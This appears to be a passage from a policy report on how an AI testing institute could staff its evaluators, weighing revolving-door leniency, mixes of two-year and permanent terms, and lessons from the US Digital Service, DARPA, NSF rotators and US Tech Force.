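Changing the cooling-off period has only a small effect, partly because staff can avoid it by staying below the threshold that triggers it. The figures vary between versions of the study. A summary of another version, Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, reports that abolishing the restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3%.

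The large figure for monitoring comes mostly from an assumption. In simplified form, an official in the model chooses a level of leniency, l, to maximise:

b × l − ½ × γ × l²

Here b is the future pay she gains from each unit of leniency, and γ (gamma) measures how much she stands to lose from leniency, given the risk of discovery. Her best level of leniency is l = b/γ, so doubling γ halves leniency regardless of the data. The model gives a reason to prefer monitoring to longer bans, because staff can't avoid monitoring by earning less, but it doesn't show that real monitoring would halve leniency.

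The model also covers the number of people who join the government but not their quality. For evidence on quality, Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite a study by Law and Long of US state utility commissioners. In states that restricted their later jobs, commissioners served shorter terms and had more trouble finding private work, which could mean that weaker candidates had applied. But the restrictions themselves would make private work harder to find, even for excellent commissioners.

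Some of these rules would probably deter AI researchers much more than others. A ban on contacting NIST matters little to an engineer, because a lab can hire her to build models and send someone else to meetings. A forced sale of shares could cost her hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a tax deferral would recover only part of that.

A one-year ban on working for any frontier lab after leaving government would also be a serious deterrent. An engineer who could earn $320,000 at a lab would lose all of it if she had no other work. The government could keep paying her salary of $195,200 while she waited, which would reduce her loss to about $125,000. That extra year would add 50% to the institute's bill for her salary on a two-year term, or 25% on a four-year term.

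## Combining temporary and permanent staff

A testing institute can hire people from AI companies for two years without putting everyone on a two-year contract. If it keeps 60 long-serving evaluators for every 40 on short terms, its average capacity, memory and recent industry experience will be about the same as if everyone served for a little under four years. Unlike a single term of that length, the mix gives the institute some staff who can remember events from much longer ago, and it lets the institute recruit people who would come for two years but not for four.

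Several American agencies have used short-term staff within a lasting organisation. The US Digital Service put almost everyone on a limited term. DARPA, a defence research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, place temporary experts alongside people who stay longer. US Tech Force, a recruitment programme that began in December 2025, sends technologists to existing departments for two years. All of these bodies build computer systems or fund research. They do not oversee their staff's former employers, so their experience is more useful for judging costs and lost knowledge than for judging whether a former lab employee would be lenient towards a lab.

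### A digital service with a four-year limit

HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, broke down when it opened in 2013. Teams that included people hired quickly from Google and other technology firms repaired it through weeks of round-the-clock coding and testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Will term limits transform government's digital service groups?*. In August 2014 the Obama administration set up the US Digital Service inside the White House budget office to give similar help to other troubled systems. A sister team, 18F, had opened that March at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing.

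Recruits typically joined for two years and could serve a second two-year term. *Digital Service Programs* (Powner, 2016) presents early Government Accountability Office (GAO) findings on both teams. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress. In November 2015 the Digital Service had about 98 people, of whom 52 were on these terms and 39 worked intermittently as consultants. Its head told GAO that it generally avoided permanent appointments to keep new staff arriving and its ideas evolving.

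GAO asked the managers of 13 early projects how satisfied they were with the Digital Service's help. All nine who replied were satisfied, six of them very satisfied. But their ratings don't show whether anyone else could maintain the team's work. The service's own records were little help in judging lasting results, since it had set performance measures for only one of its goals.

GAO also found that departments had given little thought to how temporary and permanent staff would work together. Chief information officers are legally responsible for their departments' technology, but only one of the four departments GAO examined had defined how its digital team would work with that officer. When temporary and permanent staff rarely work together, the permanent staff can easily inherit a system they don't understand.

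By 2018 the first recruits were reaching their four-year limit. The Digital Service's director of talent management told Nextgov/FCW that it had no way to make people permanent, but some agencies kept them. GSA offered a career post to Eric Mill, an 18F engineer, although an official there called such conversions one-offs. The Department of Veterans Affairs made Charles Worthington, a former deputy director of the Digital Service, its chief technology officer.

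The Federation of American Scientists' *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* draws on discussions with more than 100 people about a decade of digital service work. It describes a small pool of specialists who tried to preserve their work through oral histories, and it calls term-based hiring expedient but "not a sustainable or scalable" approach. Its evidence is testimony from people close to the teams, with no comparison group. It recommends organising teams around a lasting service, such as passport renewal, because that service must continue whoever is in charge. AISI's standing teams for cyber and for chemical and biological risks already follow a similar principle.

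On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service. It became the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), his programme to cut federal spending and staff. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that many staff left the old service over the following months, some dismissed and others resigning. The administration also closed 18F.

GAO's *DOGE* (2026) identified 206 people who worked on the programme from positions in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026. At least 128 of them (62%) had left those positions by the end of that period. The count includes White House and budget office staff as well as staff of the renamed service, so 62% isn't the service's own turnover rate.

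Nine agencies gave GAO information about 64 DOGE staff who also held positions with them. Of these, 49 had completed ethics training there, 38 had filed financial disclosures and only 18 had completed training in records management. Some of the others may have trained or filed at their home agencies. The Executive Office did not give GAO its own training records or disclosures, so GAO could not establish complete figures. The low figure for records training matters most for institutional memory, because a team that leaves quickly has little to pass on except its records.

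### Borrowed experts beside longer-serving staff

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) hires its programme managers for limited terms, typically three to five years. Many come from universities, companies or military laboratories. Contracting officers, finance staff and technical support contractors often stay longer and work for several managers in turn. The research programmes are also temporary, so a manager can often run most of a programme in one term, and her successor may start something new.

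A testing institute has no such natural break. A lab that promises in 2026 to fix a weakness may still be releasing models in 2030, and somebody has to remember the promise. Contracting and finance staff could keep the paperwork, but they would not know why a model had scored oddly on a test. So at least some of an institute's long-serving staff need to be evaluators.

NSF has more experience of mixing temporary and permanent staff in the same kind of job. It calls its temporary scientists, engineers and educators "rotators". Most remain employees of their universities, which NSF reimburses, and can serve for up to four years. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) found that these borrowed employees made up about 12% of NSF's workforce and 17% of its staff costs over the previous decade. In 2016 they made up 27% of programme directors, who recommend which research to fund.

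NSF often pairs a rotator with a permanent employee. In November 2017, six of its seven scientific directorates had a rotator in charge and a career official as deputy. One employee told GAO that a rotator who held an executive post without such a partner had caused inefficiencies for a year through unfamiliarity with NSF. GAO interviewed only a few people, but the pairing makes sense because it combines the rotator's knowledge of where the science is heading with the deputy's knowledge of what NSF has done before.

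Lerner (2015), then NSF's inspector general, examined 184 borrowed employees and told Congress in *Is NSF Properly Managing its Rotating Staff?* that each cost over $36,000 a year more than a permanent one. NSF matched their university pay, which for one executive was $301,247 when the federal limit was $179,700. It also spent about $3.8 million a year on living allowances for those who had not moved house permanently, more than the roughly $3 million it spent on extra salary.

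NSF later began asking universities to pay at least 10% of each new rotator's salary and benefits, and 54 of the first 55 did. Universities evidently value getting someone back who knows how NSF makes decisions. AI labs might be equally willing to subsidise evaluators, but an institute would then depend on the companies it tests for part of its payroll.

NSF knew much less about what it gained from rotators. Lerner found that nobody was responsible for measuring their contribution, and three years later GAO reported that NSF still had not fully evaluated it and had no strategy for balancing temporary and permanent staff. The system also affected permanent employees' careers. One complained to GAO that rotators always replaced rotators in the top jobs, although 32 of the 88 executives in the scientific directorates had previously held staff-level posts at NSF.

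Rotators also help distribute money to universities like their own, so NSF is the most like an overseer of these bodies. Lerner described one rotator whose conflicts of interest NSF handled badly throughout. When she arrived in March 2012, nobody wrote a plan for managing her ties to her home institution, although her supervisor there had already raised the problem. She put off her ethics training until 31 December, the last permitted day, despite several reminders. She also reviewed proposals that contained letters of support from her institution, including one she had written herself.

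In 2013 an ethics official asked for an independent check of the awards. Before her supervisor at NSF had received the reviewer's assessment, he told his superiors that there was no problem. The assessment found little justification for the award in question. A second reviewer saw no favouritism, but nobody had told her about the conflicts. When investigators told her about them, she said that NSF should not have made the award.

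Shortly after the rotator left NSF, her institution applied for $14 million for a project she would lead. NSF's computer system should have warned staff that she was in a one-year cooling-off period, but the application used a new identity number that had no warning attached. This is only one case, but it shows that permanent staff can fail to enforce existing rules, so an institute can't assume that they will keep temporary staff in check.

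Rotators also had power over those colleagues. Federal guidance bars people who are not federal employees from rating, disciplining or rewarding federal staff. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found 27 rotators directly supervising 197 of NSF's 2,002 employees in October 2024. Rotators held half of the 36 division director posts but only one of the 28 deputy posts beneath them. At a testing institute, a manager on secondment from a lab could influence the careers of the people who test her employer's models. A secondee could still share her expertise as an adviser or on a team that someone else leads.

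NSF has since moved rotators out of its top management posts. It also announced in an internal memo that it would cut the number of rotators from nearly 400 to about 70, according to FYI, AIP's science policy news service. Permanent staff have not been secure either. *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) reported that by February 2026 NSF had 65% of the staff it had employed a year earlier. Most of those who left had accepted an offer to resign. The NSF Office of Inspector General (2026) warned of a "substantial loss of institutional knowledge".

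### Two-year recruits who can keep their shares

Unlike members of the old Digital Service, US Tech Force members work for individual departments. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, coordinates recruitment and aimed for a first cohort of about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers. Intelligence Community News' *OPM launches US Tech Force* lists 29 initial partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google's public-sector business. Some of these companies' employees can join while on leave.

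Many technology workers receive part of their pay as shares that "vest", or become theirs in stages, as long as they stay with the company. Federal law bars officials from taking outside pay for government work, and OPM feared that recruits on leave would have to give up their unvested shares, which it called "an existential challenge" for the programme.

The Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) largely removed the obstacle. It advised that someone on unpaid leave for one or two years can generally keep receiving shares the company granted before they joined the government, provided that vesting follows the company's normal schedule and does not reward the government work. OPM asked the office to assume that recruits would recuse themselves from anything affecting their own company and would work on specific technical projects rather than policy.

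These assumptions would be hard to meet at a testing institute. An evaluator with unvested OpenAI shares could recuse herself from testing OpenAI's models, but a damaging finding about Anthropic could also raise the value of her shares. The opinion deals with a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customers and leaves aside possible complications at start-ups, so it gives little guidance on shares in a privately held lab.

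An OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the ruling would probably apply mainly to the 100 or more managers joining from partner companies (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising on AI while holding AI shares would have been "a no-go" there. The ruling makes recruitment easier, since few people will give up shares they have largely earned, but it does so by preserving a financial tie that a testing institute would want to cut.

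Recruitment to Tech Force has been slow. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that about 500 were at work by mid-November, half the original goal. Only 10 had started by May and about 60 by June. An Energy Department official complained in June that onboarding took too long, and another official blamed the preference federal hiring rules give veterans.

Slow hiring does the most harm to agencies that use short terms. In a 2021 GAO discussion with technology leaders, one participant said that bringing in a new employee took nine months on average. If posts stood empty for nine months instead of four, capacity in the earlier turnover model would be 64% with two-year terms and 89% with eight-year terms.

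No Tech Force member has finished a two-year term yet, so it is too early to say how many will stay in government. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, expects many to leave for companies, but according to OPM, he also told an interviewer that he wanted talent to be "resident in government long term". The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* recommends letting former members take government jobs without competing against outside applicants, which could serve both aims.

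The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, argued in a report that keeping the earlier digital teams might have been cheaper than closing them and creating a new programme (described in MeriTalk, 2026). Its president, Max Stier, doubted that outsiders who "parachute" in for a short time could bring lasting improvement without investment in existing staff.

### A plan for 100 evaluators

The turnover model can also show what a mixed staff would mean for an institute with 100 evaluator posts, close to the size of the British institute's technical staff. Suppose that 60 evaluators serve for 96 months, which stands in for a permanent career, and 40 serve for 24 months. With the same vacancies and learning times as before, working capacity is:

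0.6 × 93% + 0.4 × 75% ≈ 86%

The table applies the same weights to the other two measures.

| Staffing | Working capacity | Staff who were there 18 months ago | Staff with industry experience under two years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 24-month terms | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| 60 on 96 months and 40 on 24 months | 86% | 59% | 55% |
| All on 48-month terms | 87% | 63% | 50% |
| All on 96-month terms | 93% | 81% | 25% |

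Compared with an all-temporary staff, the mixed institute gets the work of about 11 additional fully effective people and has more than twice as much memory of events 18 months ago. Compared with an all-permanent staff, it loses the work of about seven people and some of that memory, but more than doubles the share of staff with recent industry experience.

Putting everyone on a four-year term would produce nearly the same averages as the mix, so combining long and short terms does not avoid the earlier trade-off between memory and recent experience. The advantage of the mix is that it keeps some people who remember further back. Half of the 60 long-serving evaluators, or 30% of the whole staff, would have been there four years earlier, compared with nobody if everyone left after 48 months. In 2030, an institute with the mix could ask 30 people who were there in 2026 what a lab had promised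 that year.

In the model, everyone arrives straight from industry. In practice, an institute might fill its permanent posts with scientists and security specialists, and most of its short-term posts with people from labs. If none of the 60 permanent staff had recent industry experience, 40% of the whole institute would have up-to-date knowledge. That would still be 40 people, and an institute with only a handful of labs to test may not need more.

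Managers would also have to spread the long-serving staff across teams. The chance that nobody on a team of five was there 18 months ago is about 0.4% if three members are permanent and two are temporary, compared with 24% if all five are on two-year terms.

Handovers cost extra money. About 20 of the 40 temporary evaluators would leave each year, and if each successor started two months before the predecessor left, the institute would pay for 40 additional months of work a year, or about 3.3 posts. Recruiting early would also end the four-month vacancies, adding the equivalent of five fully effective people, but the institute would have to pay the salaries it saved while those posts were empty.

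The overlap is worth 3.3 posts only if people learn enough from each other. If working beside a predecessor cut a newcomer's learning time from six months to four, the institute would gain one month of full work per newcomer, or about 1.7 posts a year, which is half of what the overlap uses. To make up the other half, staff would have to pass on knowledge that nobody had thought to write down, such as which of a company's explanations had turned out to be wrong.

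### Keeping knowledge when people leave

Staggered terms prevent a sudden loss of staff. If all 40 temporary evaluators joined in the same month, the institute would lose 40% of its evaluators at once two years later. With evenly spread start dates, about five would leave every three months. An institute that had already hired a large group together could spread their departures by extending a quarter of the contracts by six months, another quarter by a year and another by 18 months. Staggering doesn't preserve what each person knows, but it means experienced colleagues are still there when someone leaves.

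Sharing test code keeps tests from being lost when staff leave. The British institute's Inspect software does this for tests that can be public, and an internal store could do the same for those that developers must not see. But saved code is of little use after its author leaves if no one else can repair it. An institute could require that at least two people, one of them permanent, know how to run and change each important evaluation. It could also occasionally ask someone who had not built a test to rerun it on an old model and check whether the scores matched.

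Decision records preserve reasons that can't be recovered from code, such as why a team dropped a test or trusted a company's assurance. Lerner found that at least some NSF rotators believed they could bind their successors to their undocumented funding decisions. For one award, the official record named a decision-maker who had not considered it independently. An evaluator's record could list the approaches that failed, any doubts about the result, what the lab promised and by when, and who changed the conclusion before it reached ministers. Recording who changed the conclusion would also make leniency easier to spot later.

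Keeping good records takes time that staff could spend on testing. Two hours of record-keeping in a 40-hour week would take up 5% of everyone's time, equivalent to five posts in an institute of 100, which is more than the two-month overlap requires. Managers could reduce the burden by asking for full records only when someone disputes a finding, a company makes a commitment or an evaluator is about to leave.

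Allowing temporary staff to move into permanent posts lets the institute keep people who would like to stay. The institute would need to fill seven or eight of its 60 permanent posts each year, and could fill them all by keeping just over a third of the 20 temporary evaluators whose terms were ending. Everyone in a permanent post would then have started it after two years at the institute. In the model, the share of staff who were there 18 months ago would rise from 59% to 70%, while the share with recent industry experience would fall from 55% to 40%.

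The chance of a permanent job could also change how temporary staff behave. Gailmard and Patty's theory implies that people have more reason to learn an agency's own procedures if they may be able to stay. An evaluator who might be kept on also has less need to please the labs that could hire her, but more need to please her manager. The New York Fed's treatment of awkward examiners shows why that could be a problem, so people from outside her team should help decide who stays.

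Higher pay prevents some resignations and persuades some people to accept permanent posts they would otherwise refuse. In GAO's *Digital Services* (2021), the record of its discussion with technology leaders, one participant said that term staff at one agency had left for better-paid industry jobs as soon as their terms ended. The agency had also lost most of the people it hired into permanent AI jobs because it did not have projects or computer systems ready when they arrived. Higher pay would not have solved that problem, but a testing institute with early access to new models is less likely to have it.

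NSF paid its visitors more than their permanent colleagues. An institute worried about losing institutional memory might instead spend any extra money on the people it wants to keep. Raising the salaries of 60 permanent evaluators by £20,000 each would cost £1.2 million a year before pensions and tax, less than 2% of the British institute's budget. The raise would not match a lab's salary, but it might keep someone who was already inclined to stay. The American centre has much less money for such raises, since 100 evaluators at the bottom of its advertised salary range would cost more than its whole budget.
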